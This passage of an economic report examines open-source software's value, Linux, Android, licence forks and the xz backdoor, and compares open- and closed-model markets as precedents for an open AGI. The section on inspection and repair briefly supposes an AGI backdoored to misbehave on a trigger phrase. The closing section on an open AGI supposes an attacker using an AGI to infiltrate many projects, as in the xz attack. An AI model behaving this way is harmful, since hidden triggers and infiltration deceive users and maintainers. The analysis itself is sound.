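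Wright, Nagle and Greenstein (2023), in *Open Source Software and Global Entrepreneurship*, addressed that problem with instrumental variables, which are outside influences that should change how much open-source work a country does without directly changing how many companies its people start. One was how much open-source work the country's three largest trading partners did, and another was government policy on open source in 64 countries, according to AcaWiki's summary of the study. A 1% increase in contributions led to 0.1% to 0.5% more new technology companies and 0.97% more financing by value. The policy instrument is open to doubt because a government that promotes open source may also promote start-ups in other ways.

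Wright and colleagues also found that open source adds to a country's existing strengths rather than replacing them, and that countries need skilled people before they benefit. Nagle found the same pattern among companies in *Crowdsourced digital goods and firm productivity*. Free software raised productivity at firms that already had complementary capabilities but had no effect at the others. The gains were small. The published version (Nagle, 2019) reports that a 1% increase in use raised productivity by 0.002% to 0.008%, so doubling use would add well under 1%. *Open Source, ICT Infrastructure and Firm Performance* (Cerquera and Müller, 2009), a survey of German firms, found no effect on productivity from open-source server systems and a negative effect from open-source operating systems on PCs, which it attributed to implementation costs.

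An AGI might weaken this pattern, because it could do much of the skilled work that companies need in order to use free software well. A small firm with no IT department could ask the AGI to install and maintain its systems. But an AGI might not run on the computers that companies already own, as most ordinary programs do.

### Why people write code and give it away

*Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (Lerner and Tirole, 2002) argues that self-interest explains much of what looks like generosity in open-source development. Programmers who work on an open-source project give up time they could have spent on paid work or study, but they may fix a problem at work or enjoy the task. Later, the work may bring them job offers, access to investors or the respect of other programmers.

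Lerner and Tirole group these later rewards together as signalling, because in each case the programmer is showing talent to an audience. Open code suits this purpose well because outsiders can see who wrote each part, whether it worked and how hard the problem was, none of which they can see in a closed product. In three of the four projects Lerner and Tirole studied, the founder started with a practical problem at work. The exception was Linux, which Linus Torvalds began mainly out of curiosity. Participation was already very unequal. In one analysis they cite, of nearly 13,000 contributors, the most active tenth wrote 72% of the code.

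Money can weaken these motives. *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source* (Conti, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) studied a GitHub programme that lets users sponsor developers. Developers who joined the programme increased their output after it launched, but those who received sponsorship then created fewer new projects, regardless of how much they were paid. The programme still seems to have increased innovation overall.

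Companies that release code can profit from complements, as they can with free AI models. Lerner and Tirole think releasing code is most tempting for a company that is too small to compete in the program's own market or has fallen behind the leader. This fits Habibi's finding that developers tend to keep a model closed when it is far ahead of existing open ones.

They doubted that the open-source process would transfer easily to other industries. It works best when people can divide a project into modules and improve each one separately. When Netscape opened part of its browser's code in 1998, outsiders made only about two dozen contributions in the first year, largely because its parts depended too heavily on each other. The process also suits work that needs little capital beyond a computer the programmer already has. Training an AGI would probably meet neither condition. Volunteers can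 write tools around a model, but they can't easily repair one part of its weights while others work on the rest, and few could pay for a training run. The motives that produced Linux therefore give little reason to expect volunteers to build an open AGI.

### Benefits to users and income to owners

Together, these studies provide good evidence that free software saved its users a lot of money, and weaker evidence that it helped new companies start. They provide much less evidence about who kept the savings. A company that pays nothing for its database might cut its prices, raise wages or pay its shareholders more, and the estimate of replacement cost would be the same in each case.

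*The Private Value of Open-Source Innovation* (Emery, Lim and Ye, 2024) comes closer to measuring who profits. It measures how the share prices of American companies moved in the three days after each company published a project on GitHub. By this measure, the projects were worth nearly $25 billion to the companies that released them. Amazon and Microsoft each received nearly $8 billion, together almost two thirds of the total. Companies with less competition tended to gain more from each project.

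Emery and colleagues estimated the value of open-source projects from three days of share prices. This measure is noisy, but the projects investors valued most later became more popular with users. When they repeated the test 500 times with random release dates, the link was never as strong. They also found that projects that stood alone tended to be worth more than those that complemented a company's products. This is only weak evidence against Lerner and Tirole's account, because an AI model judged which projects were complements, and investors may not see in three days how a free program will help sales years later.

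The $25 billion covers only what listed companies gained by releasing their own projects. It excludes what Amazon and others earned by using other people's code, and the income of independent maintainers. Many maintainers receive little or nothing from users, as Gaynor observes in *Putting a Price Tag on Open Source*, and some don't want payment. None of these figures, whether based on rewriting costs or share prices, includes the value of control, such as the final say Torvalds still had over what went into Linux when Lerner and Tirole wrote.

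## Who gained income and control from open-source software

Case histories show more clearly than economic statistics who profited from open-source code and who made decisions about it. The best-documented cases are Linux, Android, four server programs whose owners withdrew their open licences, and xz, a small compression tool that an attacker nearly used to break into Linux servers around the world.

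### Linux and Red Hat

Anyone may copy, change or sell the Linux operating system. Red Hat built a business on it by selling subscriptions to a tested version, with security fixes, technical help and years of predictable updates. Customers could have used the code for free, but they paid because a server failure can cost a business such as a bank far more than a subscription.

Red Hat's revenue rose 15% to $3.4 billion in its 2019 financial year, according to IBM (2019), which bought the company for $34 billion. The deal closed in July 2019 (Murray, 2019, *IBM Completes Red Hat Acquisition in Bid To Become ‘Incumbent Disruptor’*). IBM described Red Hat's subscriptions as a high-margin business with high renewal rates. IBM's accounts imply that Red Hat had billed customers about $2.8 billion for service it had not yet provided.

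Red Hat earned this money without controlling Linux. Linus Torvalds kept the final say over the core of the system, and programmers at many other companies wrote parts of it. Red Hat also could not stop others from rebuilding its version from the source code and giving it away, as the CentOS project did for years. It therefore had to keep its service good enough that customers would pay for it when they could get the software for free.

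### Android

Google bought the original developer of the Android phone operating system in 2005 and publishes the source code of each new version. Google gets most of its income from search advertising, so Android was valuable mainly as a way to keep people using Google Search when they moved from computers to phones. By 2018 about 80% of the world's smart mobile devices ran on Android, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €4.34 billion for illegal practices regarding Android mobile devices* (2018).

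The published code covers a phone's basic functions. It leaves out Google's own apps, including the Play Store, which supplied more than 90% of the apps that people downloaded to Android devices outside China. Phone makers told the Commission that the store was a "must-have", because buyers expected to find it on a new phone and could not lawfully install it themselves. Google used the store to set terms:

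- A manufacturer that wanted the Play Store also had to install Google Search and the Chrome browser.
- It had to promise not to sell even one device running a version of Android that Google had not approved.
- Until 2014, Google also paid some large manufacturers and network operators to install no rival search service on their devices.

Under the second condition, a company that sold even one model with another version of Android would have lost the Play Store on all its phones. The Commission found that this kept several large manufacturers from selling devices with Fire OS, Amazon's version of Android. Google argued that it had to prevent Android from splitting into incompatible versions. The Commission answered that Google could have set technical standards for devices carrying its own apps without banning devices that ran other versions.

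Pre-installation also seems to have had a large effect on which search engine people used. In 2016, more than 95% of searches on Android devices went through Google, compared with less than 25% on Windows phones, which came with Microsoft's Bing. People who chose a Windows phone may already have preferred Microsoft's products, so pre-installation probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But the EU courts found that Google had not shown that users' preferences or the quality of its services alone explained these figures.

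The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018. A lower court rejected the part of the case about revenue-sharing payments and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion, and Google lost its final appeal in July 2026, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026). The Commission considered the ban on unapproved versions of Android illegal from 2011, fifteen years before the final ruling. Google's power over the store is still in dispute. Later in July, the Commission fined Google another €430 million for limiting how businesses on Google Play could direct customers to other, often cheaper, places to buy, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026).

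Google's store is largely absent in China, where phone makers sell Android devices with their own app stores. The open code gave manufacturers much more independence there than elsewhere, because they had another source of apps.

### Companies that withdrew their open licences

The companies MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis each led the development of a program that businesses use to run online services. The MongoDB and Redis programs are databases, Elastic's Elasticsearch is a search engine, and HashiCorp's Terraform sets up cloud servers. The companies gave their programs away and sold hosting, support or extra features. But a cloud provider such as Amazon already had data centres and millions of customers, so it could sell the same programs as a service without having paid to develop them.

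MongoDB acted first, introducing a new licence in October 2018. Its co-founder Eliot Horowitz complained that cloud companies could "capture all of the value while contributing little back to the community". The company had spent about $300 million on research and development over the previous decade, according to MongoDB (2018). The new licence let people keep using and changing the database, but anyone who sold it as a service had to publish all the software they used to provide that service, which for a cloud company could include its own management and backup tools. The Open Source Initiative does not accept the licence as open source.

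The other three companies later made similar changes for similar reasons. In each case, other developers responded with a fork, a separate project that starts from a copy of the existing code. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (Foster, 2024) compared who wrote the code before and after each fork.

| Program | Licence change | Fork | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB | October 2018 | None that lasted | The company's hosting business grew |
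| Elasticsearch | February 2021 | OpenSearch, started by Amazon two months later | Elastic restored an open licence as an option in August 2024; Amazon handed OpenSearch to the nonprofit Linux Foundation in September |
| Terraform | August 2023 | OpenTofu, 15 days later | 31 regular contributors from 11 organisations in the first year |
| Redis | March 2024 | Valkey, eight days later | Redis restored an open licence as an option in May 2025 |

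The original licences of Elasticsearch and Terraform let outsiders use the programs, but outsiders had little part in developing them. In the year before each licence changed, the owner's employees wrote more than 90% of the new code. Redis depended much more on outsiders. In its last year under the old licence, twelve regular contributors from other companies made 54% of the changes, although Redis's own staff added more lines of code. None of the twelve contributed regularly in the six months after the change. Eighteen of the first 29 regular contributors to Valkey, a fork of Redis, had previously worked on Redis.

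Redis promised in 2018 that its core program would "always remain BSD", its original licence, according to RedMonk (2024), an industry analyst firm. Redis later changed the licence, but the existing code remained available under BSD, so others could use it to build Valkey. In *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license*, Redis's chief executive, Trollope (2025), says the change achieved its goal, because Amazon and Google now maintain their own version. He admits that it also damaged the company's relationship with outside developers.

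Changing the licence doesn't seem to have brought much extra income. In *Software Licensing Changes and Their Impact on Financial Outcomes*, RedMonk (2024) examined four listed companies: MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Confluent. Their revenue grew at about the same rate after the change as before. MongoDB's market value rose greatly, while HashiCorp's fell. Four companies are too few to isolate the effect of a licence change, and growth might have slowed if they had kept their old licences.

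The forks have lasted, at least as development projects. Two years after the split, programmers were making changes to Valkey slightly faster than to Redis, according to RedMonk's *Two Years of Valkey* (2026). Amazon supplied 30 of Valkey's contributors, far more than any other company. These figures don't show how many people use each program. AWS's *Valkey turns two* describes Valkey as the default choice at nearly every major cloud provider, but AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sells a Valkey service.

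Cloud companies have not taken all the income from MongoDB's software. MongoDB's own revenue reached $2.46 billion in the year to January 2026, according to MongoDB (2026). Atlas, its hosted service, brought in three quarters of its revenue in the quarter to October 2025, according to MongoDB (2025). The company had still accumulated losses of $1.9 billion by January 2026, though it made an operating profit of $34.1 million in the quarter to October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *MongoDB Raises Fiscal 2027 Outlook as Revenue Grows 24%* (2026).

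MongoDB's earlier licence may partly explain why it has no lasting fork. It required companies that modified the database and sold it as a service to publish their changes or buy a commercial licence. The other three programs had more permissive licences, so cloud companies could fork them with fewer obligations.

### How the right to fork limits an owner

An open licence covers every version the owner has already released under it. If the owner later imposes new terms, other people can take the last open version and keep developing it under a different name. The owner can therefore charge more or neglect the program only until users would be better off leaving.

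An invented example shows roughly where that limit lies. Suppose a fork needs 30 programmers who each cost $300,000 a year, or $9 million in total. If 100 companies that depend on the program split this equally, each pays $90,000 a year. If the owner tries to charge them much more than that, they have a reason to fork. But they would still have to organise, and each would prefer that the others paid. A very large user can avoid this problem by paying for the fork alone.

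Companies with a commercial interest in the software wrote much of the new code in the recent forks. Amazon created OpenSearch so that it could keep selling a search service, and its employees wrote 80% of the new code in the first year. More than half of OpenTofu's new code came from Spacelift, whose product competes with HashiCorp's. Small users also benefited because they could keep using an open version, but they depended on these companies to maintain it.

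An owner can change the licence on future versions only if it has the rights to all the code, which companies usually obtain by having contributors sign an agreement. Linux has thousands of copyright holders, so no company could change its licence as Redis did with its database. Even an owner with the rights may lose the project. In 2004, XFree86, a program that handled graphics on Linux computers, changed its licence, and developers forked it. Companies and other developers backed the fork, so the original fell out of use.

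The right to fork covers only the code, so the original owner keeps the product's name and customers. Elastic said it was glad that Amazon had forked its software and agreed to rename its service, because customers would no longer confuse the two. The limit was more serious on phones. Amazon had the right to create Fire OS from Android, but this was of little use to manufacturers, who would lose the Play Store if they sold devices running it.

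### The xz backdoor

Many Linux systems use xz to compress files. Lasse Collin designed its file format with help from others between 2005 and 2008. Years later he was still maintaining the program, alone and unpaid. Companies that relied on it had no contract with him and no say in who might replace him.

An account named Jia Tan began offering help in late 2021. The next year, newcomers to the project's mailing list complained that Collin was updating xz too slowly, according to Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024). Jia Tan eventually became co-maintainer and could add code without anyone's approval, The Intercept (2024) reported. In early 2024, two new releases of xz contained a backdoor, hidden code that interfered with the program people use to log in to Linux servers remotely.

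Andres Freund, a software engineer, found the xz backdoor because logins on a test system were using too much computing power. One failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He published his findings on 29 March 2024 in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, before most versions of Linux had included the backdoored releases. The programmer Russ Cox writes in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* that it seems to be the first serious known attack of this kind on widely used open-source software.

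Openness made the investigation much easier. Freund could trace the slow logins to xz and compare the project's public code with its release files, where he found a part of the backdoor that was missing from the public code. Another programmer extracted the malicious code for study. But nobody had found the backdoor by reviewing the code, even though most of the backdoor was public. The project's openness to new contributors had also given the attacker a way in. Freund's success shows that outsiders can find such an attack, but not how many others they have missed.

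### The pattern and its exceptions

In all of these cases, free code made it easier to enter the market for that kind of software. Red Hat could sell an operating system mostly written by others, phone makers did not need to develop their own operating systems, and Amazon could offer a search service built on Elastic's work. Most of the income went to companies that supplied something scarce alongside the code.

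| Case | What became free | What stayed scarce | Who earned from the scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | An operating system | Testing and reliable support | Red Hat, then IBM |
| Android | Basic phone software | An app store that buyers expected | Google |
| Relicensed programs | Server software | Hosting and existing customers | Cloud companies, and MongoDB through its own hosting |
| xz | A compression tool | A trusted maintainer's time | Nobody |

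Red Hat's Linux support and Google's Play Store were complements of free code, as chips are of free model weights. How much power a supplier gained depended on whether rivals could offer the same thing. Red Hat's customers could hire another company or support Linux themselves, so Red Hat could not dictate how they used Linux. Android phone makers outside China had no good alternative to the Play Store. The store also became harder to replace as it grew, because users attracted developers, whose apps attracted more users.

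The xz case only partly fits the pattern. Collin's time was scarce and gave him control of an important program, but it earned him nothing because he didn't charge and his users didn't offer to pay. That left him short of help, which made it hard to turn away a volunteer who seemed keen. Control over free code can therefore go to whoever is willing to do the work, who in this case was an attacker.

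Users probably kept most of the benefit in every case, even if the $8.8 trillion estimate of open source's value is far too high. These cases are famous, and people tend to write about projects in which someone made a fortune or something went wrong. Many free programs have never given any company much income or power, so the pattern is a better guide to software with large commercial value, which an AGI would have.

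### Would an open AGI follow the same pattern?

Most of the differences between AGI and ordinary software make openness less likely to spread the gains widely. The main exception is that an AGI could do much of the skilled work that was scarce in these cases.

About 30 regular contributors were enough to keep OpenTofu or Valkey going. A fork of an AGI would need very little work as long as its users were happy with the released version, but building a better one could require a new training run. If that cost $1 billion, the 100 companies in the earlier example would each have to pay $10 million instead of $90,000. They would also have to raise the money before knowing whether the new model would be any good, whereas programmers can improve a database one piece at a time. The threat to fork would therefore put less pressure on an AGI's developer to keep sharing, which weakens the expectation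 that openness spreads gains.

Being stuck with an old AGI matters more if released AGIs go out of date quickly. Last year's AGI would still be able to do expert work, which could be enough for a hospital or a school, but perhaps not for a trading firm whose rivals had a better one. Amazon and other very large companies could afford training runs that smaller users could not, so they would probably have even more influence over forks of an AGI than they have had over forks of software.

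**Inspection and repair.** Freund could trace a slow login to particular lines of code, but researchers can't yet read a model's weights as programmers read source code. If someone had tampered with an AGI's training so that it misbehaved only in response to a certain phrase, a user with the complete weights might never find the problem. Repair is also less precise, because fine-tuning a model to remove one behaviour may alter others, whereas a programmer can replace one faulty line of a database's code and leave the rest alone.

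The original developer of an open-weight AGI would have the training data and records, so it would understand the system better than anyone who had only the weights. This weakens the case for openness as a way to spread control more than as a way to spread income, because a business can profit from an AGI that it can't explain. Publishing the data and training code would narrow the gap in understanding, and even weights alone are easier to study than a closed model.

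When an outsider fixed a fault in Redis, the company could add the fix to the main program, and every later user would benefit. Alibaba has no comparable way to combine the many modified versions of its Qwen models into a better Qwen. Developers can merge some related models and learn from what others try, but most of the work stays in separate copies, and the original developer decides what goes into the next model.

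This also weakens the expectation, but less than it would if all open-source software relied on contributions from its users. Elastic and HashiCorp wrote nearly all of their own code, and their programs were still very useful to other people. An open AGI could also bring wide benefits without any contributions from its users, but they would have little influence on its successor, and the developer would gain less from publishing it.

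A company can run Linux on a computer it already owns for little more than the price of electricity, but it would have to pay for compute for every hour an AGI worked. Relicensing disputes such as the one over Elasticsearch are therefore a closer precedent for open AGI than Linux is. Amazon could profit from Elasticsearch without having developed it because it had the machines and the customers, and the owners of large data centres would have the same advantage with an open AGI.

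This difference probably weakens the expectation most, unless compute becomes plentiful or AGI runs on cheap hardware. If chips were scarce, their owners could collect rent and refuse to serve some users, as Google could withhold the Play Store. With many independent hosts and spare capacity, the market would be more like the one for Linux support.

Most of what stayed scarce around open-source software was skilled labour. If an AGI could do that labour cheaply, a small company could use its own copy to maintain a fork or provide the support that Red Hat sells. With an AGI assistant he controlled, Collin could have had constant help with xz instead of relying on a stranger. AGI might also lower the cost of forking AGI itself by doing part of the research for the next model, though the training run would still need chips.

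Free AGI labour strengthens the expectation that openness would spread gains to users, but weakens it for the programmers and support staff who now earn a living from open-source software, because AGI would compete with them for work. It would also help attackers. Whoever was behind Jia Tan spent more than two years winning the trust of one project, and an attacker with enough compute could have an AGI do the same to hundreds of projects at once.

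Even an AGI that wrote excellent software could not supply everything that was scarce in these cases. It could quickly write an app store for an Android fork, but the store would open with no customers, and phone makers would still have to choose between it and Google's.

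## Usage data and surveys of the market for open models

Buyers already choose between open and closed AI models, so the AI market is a closer precedent for open AGI than older software is. Usage data are incomplete because closed developers keep most of their figures private and nobody can count what people run on their own machines. Many published figures therefore come from gateways, which are companies that pass a customer's requests to whichever model the customer picks.

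### Prices and shares in 2025

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied one gateway, OpenRouter, from May to September 2025. Nagle co-authored the $8.8 trillion estimate for open-source software and is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. They estimate that OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the inference market, excluding chatbot subscriptions.

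Closed models processed about 80% of the tokens counted (the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes) and brought in about 96% of the revenue, because they cost roughly six times as much per token. In one September week, customers spent $2.7 million on Anthropic's models and $76,000 on those of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models brought in the most revenue among open models. Other companies that host DeepSeek's models probably received part of the $76,000.

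The prices fit the prediction that competing hosts will undercut each other. OpenRouter's customers could get DeepSeek-V3 from 16 hosts but GPT-5 only from OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Claude Sonnet 4 cost the same on all five services that offered it, which suggests that Anthropic set the price. Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). Nagle and Yue attribute most of the price gap to competition, but they could not observe what the closed models cost to run.

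The gap in ability was much smaller than the gap in price. Weighted by use, open models scored about 90% as high as closed models on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions. Open models took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed score on that test in the first half of 2024, and 13 weeks a year later.

### How Nagle and Yue reached $24.8 billion

For each week from June to August 2025, Nagle and Yue took every closed model on OpenRouter and looked for an open model that was cheaper and scored higher on a benchmark. They found one for 92% of the closed models, and those models accounted for 79% of closed-model tokens. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored 75% on GPQA and cost $0.18 per million tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67% and cost $2.

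Nagle and Yue then calculated what customers would have paid if all use of each outclassed closed model had moved to an open rival. They repeated the calculation with four benchmarks and three ways of choosing the rival: the best, the cheapest, or the best value for money. Customers would have saved between 57% and 80% of their OpenRouter spending, with a median of 70.6%. They applied the median to a total market of $35.1 billion for 2025, which gives $24.8 billion in unrealised savings.

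The market size is the weakest part of this estimate. It is based on a mid-2025 figure of $8.4 billion from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which Nagle and Yue treated as six months' spending. They assumed exponential growth, which added $26.7 billion for the second half of the year. With linear growth, the market would be $21.2 billion and the saving about $15 billion.

Menlo may also have meant the $8.4 billion as an annual rate. BigDATAwire (2025) reported it as a rise from $3.5 billion in six months. Menlo later estimated $12.5 billion for the whole of 2025, which would leave only $4.1 billion for the second half if companies had already spent $8.4 billion in the first. A market of $12.5 billion would put the saving at about $8.8 billion. Two other methods in the paper produced market estimates above $35.1 billion, but they depend on rougher assumptions about Google's and OpenAI's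 businesses.

Some of the saving also has little to do with openness. Nagle and Yue estimated that if open models did not exist, the extra cost to their users would be only 1.0% to 3.5% of OpenRouter's revenue. Many open models had cheap closed substitutes, so customers paying for an expensive, outdated closed model could have saved money by switching to a newer closed one.

### Why buyers paid more for closed models

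Nagle and Yue found that open models were used 63% to 88% less than comparable closed ones, after allowing for price and benchmark scores. They list ten possible explanations, the main ones being hidden differences in quality, switching costs, and ignorance of the alternatives. They don't claim that openness caused the gap.

Tests with public questions may miss differences in quality because developers can tune models to do well on them. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared models on 17 tests and found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Mozilla also found large gaps on particular kinds of work in 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89% of the time at finding several facts in a very long text, compared with 41% for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. In a comparison of professional work, Anthropic's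 Claude Fable 5 led the open Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means winning about 63% of direct comparisons.

Small differences in quality can outweigh large differences in price. Suppose a task costs $2 with a closed model and 25 cents with an open one, and an engineer who costs $105 an hour checks the result. The saving of $1.75 pays for one minute of the engineer's time. If the open model's answer takes two minutes longer to check, the closed model is cheaper. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2025) reported that demand on OpenRouter responded only weakly to price, which is consistent with this.

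Technical barriers to switching models look less important, at least on gateways. *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (Vercel, 2026) describes changing models on Vercel's gateway as a one-line edit. Three quarters of the larger teams there changed at least a tenth of their mix of models between June and July 2026. When Fable 5 returned that month after its suspension under American export controls, its volume returned to almost exactly its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it were new to it. Customers who sign up for a gateway probably like to switch, though. A bank that has spent months on security reviews and on instructions tuned to one model may find switching much harder.

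Some of the choices are also due to ignorance. Nagle and Yue met organisations that feared foreign agents could intercept their requests to a foreign-trained model even if the organisations ran it on their own computers.

If buyers chose closed models for their quality, an open AGI that matched the best closed system could take customers quickly. If contracts and reputation mattered more, customers would switch more slowly.

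### The surge in open-model traffic in 2026

Open-weight models gained share quickly in 2026. On Vercel's gateway, they rose from 11% of tokens in April to 36% in July. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that they reached 56% in August, and they were above 70% in Vercel's October index, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026). Their share also grew on OpenRouter, where Tunguz put it at 69% of tokens in late August and Mozilla found that seven of the ten most used models that month were open-weight models from China.

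Large companies also shifted toward open-weight models. In a Databricks index based on the AI traffic of thousands of enterprises, these models rose from 7.3% of tokens in July to 30.9% in November, according to Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*.

Spending on open models grew as well, but from a much lower level.

| Market measured | Date | Open share of tokens | Open share of spending |
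|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter (Nagle and Yue) | May to September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| Vercel's gateway (Vercel) | June 2026 | 29% | under 4% |
| Vercel's gateway (Vercel) | July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| Vercel's gateway (Vaughan-Nichols) | August 2026 | 56% | 14% |

More than 90% of July's growth in open-model spending on Vercel's gateway went to two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.ai, which had just released models built for long tasks. Customers paid more than eleven times as much per token for these models as for DeepSeek's. This supports the explanation based on quality, because buyers spent more on open models once those models could do more valuable work. It also suggests that an open AGI would cost more to use than the cheap open models of 2025. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that when Moonshot launched that model in October, it charged the same price as OpenAI did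 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Moonshot had not yet published the weights, so no other hosts could compete with it.

### Where the figure of 88% comes from

*2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, a Menlo Ventures report by Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold 88% of enterprise use of AI models through APIs. In November 2025, Menlo surveyed 495 AI decision-makers at American companies, who reported what share of their AI work each model did. Menlo weighted the answers by the scale of each company's use and checked the results against public financial figures.

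In a survey by the venture capital firm Menlo, Tully and colleagues report shares of usage, which they say in their notes approximate dollars spent. Anthropic had 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Open models had 11%, down from 19% a year earlier, and Chinese open models had about 1%. Menlo has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter. In a survey by another venture capital firm, a16z, OpenAI had about 56% of companies' spending, so the split among closed developers is uncertain, but in both surveys they received most of the money.

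The 88% figure is compatible with open models handling most of the traffic on OpenRouter, partly because the survey came before the 2026 surge. In a new survey, the share for open models would probably be higher than 11%.

Gateways are also a small and unusual part of the market, since many large companies buy directly from a developer or a cloud provider. If a gateway handles 1% of all use, a rise in its open share from 21% to 69% adds only about half a percentage point to the whole market's open share. OpenRouter may now handle more than 1%. Its weekly traffic grew from 5.4 trillion tokens in early December 2025 to 250 trillion in late November 2026, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). But among American businesses that pay for AI through the spending platform Ramp, only 6.1% paid a company that hosts open models in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January, Fortune (2026) reported.

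Market shares also depend on whether they are measured by tokens or by spending. Vercel's figures for August imply that a token from a closed model cost nearly eight times as much as one from an open model. In July, Anthropic accounted for 65% of spending on Vercel's gateway but 30% of tokens.

Tokens have also become a worse measure of useful work. AI agents sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens by November 2026, up from 19% a year earlier, and an agent may reread its own work dozens or hundreds of times during one task. A cheap model that does long, repetitive jobs can therefore account for most of the tokens without doing most of the valuable work.

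### How far open models lag

The share of customers who will pay for a closed model depends partly on how far ahead of open models it is. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag on an index that combines many tests. He took an open model's score and found the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

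A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at release in 2024 and DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, so Raschka's figures don't show open models steadily closing the gap.

Averages over a longer period are a better guide to the lag than any single day. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index, up from an earlier average of three. The lag also depends on the index. In October, Willison reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored slightly above Claude Fable 5.1 on one index, but on the index Raschka used, from the same testing firm, Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level two months before Kimi's weights came out. The lag also varies by skill and is longer for cyberattacks.

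Mozilla estimated that, with a lag of 4.4 months, closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models could. In its data, the length of tasks that closed models could complete with a 50% success rate doubled every 5.5 months, which gives a ratio of 2^(4.4/5.5). Buyers gain nothing from this advantage if open models can already handle their tasks, but they have to pay for a closed model if their tasks are too long for open models and short enough for closed ones.

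All these measures leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The public lag therefore understates how far open models trail what the leading developers can use themselves. This could matter greatly for AGI, because a developer could use an unreleased AGI for its own research or business while the public figures still showed a lag of three months.

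### Who makes the models that people download

Gateway data excludes people who download a model and run it themselves. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's records of 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. To filter out automatic activity, it counts at most one download per user per day and, for many results, only downloads within a year of a model's creation.

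Until late 2022, models made by Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. Then the image generator Stable Diffusion appeared, and many hobbyists and online groups began to publish their own adaptations. The table shows who made the models people downloaded, counting only models created in the year to August 2025.

| Origin of the model | Share of downloads |
|---|---|
| Individuals without a known affiliation | 33.8% |
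| International and online groups | 23.8% |
| China | 17.1% |
| United States | 15.8% |
| Other countries | 9.5% |

Part of this apparently wide spread of power comes from how Longpre and colleagues assign credit. They credit each model to whoever uploaded it, even if it adapts someone else's. The most downloaded source that year, with 16.4% of downloads, was lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other developers' models. DeepSeek came second with 9.6%. Longpre and colleagues describe a new layer of such intermediaries, who compress and adapt models for users.

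Even when adaptations are credited to the original developer, the share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20% to more than half. But a download of a tiny image tool counts as much as a download of a leading language model, and a hosting company can serve millions of people from one copy. Nagle and Yue found that companies had made every language model that customers used heavily on OpenRouter. Interconnects describes the adoption of open models as highly concentrated, even though many companies release them.

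The two kinds of data suggest that open weights spread the power to adapt a model much more widely than the power to create one. People who adapt models also know less about them than they used to. The share of downloads going to models whose developers disclosed available training data fell from 79% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

### The gap between trying a model and relying on it

Mozilla's 2026 survey of developers, run with the research firm SlashData, found that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones. These groups add up to 100%, so the figures cover only developers who already use AI models. A developer who tries an open model once a week also counts the same as one who runs a business on it.

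Open models were 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to reach production, meaning regular use in a working product or service. Larger companies were better at getting closed models into production, but no better with open ones. From this, Mozilla concludes that the problem is a lack of good tools rather than money. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, so it has some interest in blaming the tools instead of the models, but developers' answers give its view some support.

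| Difficulty with open models | Developers who named it |
|---|---|
| Cost of infrastructure or compute | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Performance not good enough | 17% |

Developers who had given up on open models cited cost about as often as those who still used them, but complained more about running the models day to day. A closed service includes this work in its price, which may explain part of the premium that puzzled Nagle and Yue. Closed developers would lose much of this advantage if an AGI could do the work itself.

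### Nvidia's revenue and the income from models

If scarce compute earns rent, chip makers should take a large share of the money in AI, and Nvidia's results fit this. Xinhua (2026), in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres. Net income was $65.3 billion, or 56% of revenue.

Anthropic, which took the largest share of spending in Menlo's survey, had annualised revenue above $65 billion in August 2026, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Nvidia's annualised sales were about seven times as high, and its profit in one quarter roughly equalled Anthropic's annualised revenue. This comparison exaggerates the gap between chipmakers and model developers because it leaves out OpenAI, Google and all other developers. Still, Nvidia's high profit margin on such large sales is hard to explain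 unless its chips are scarce or difficult to replace.

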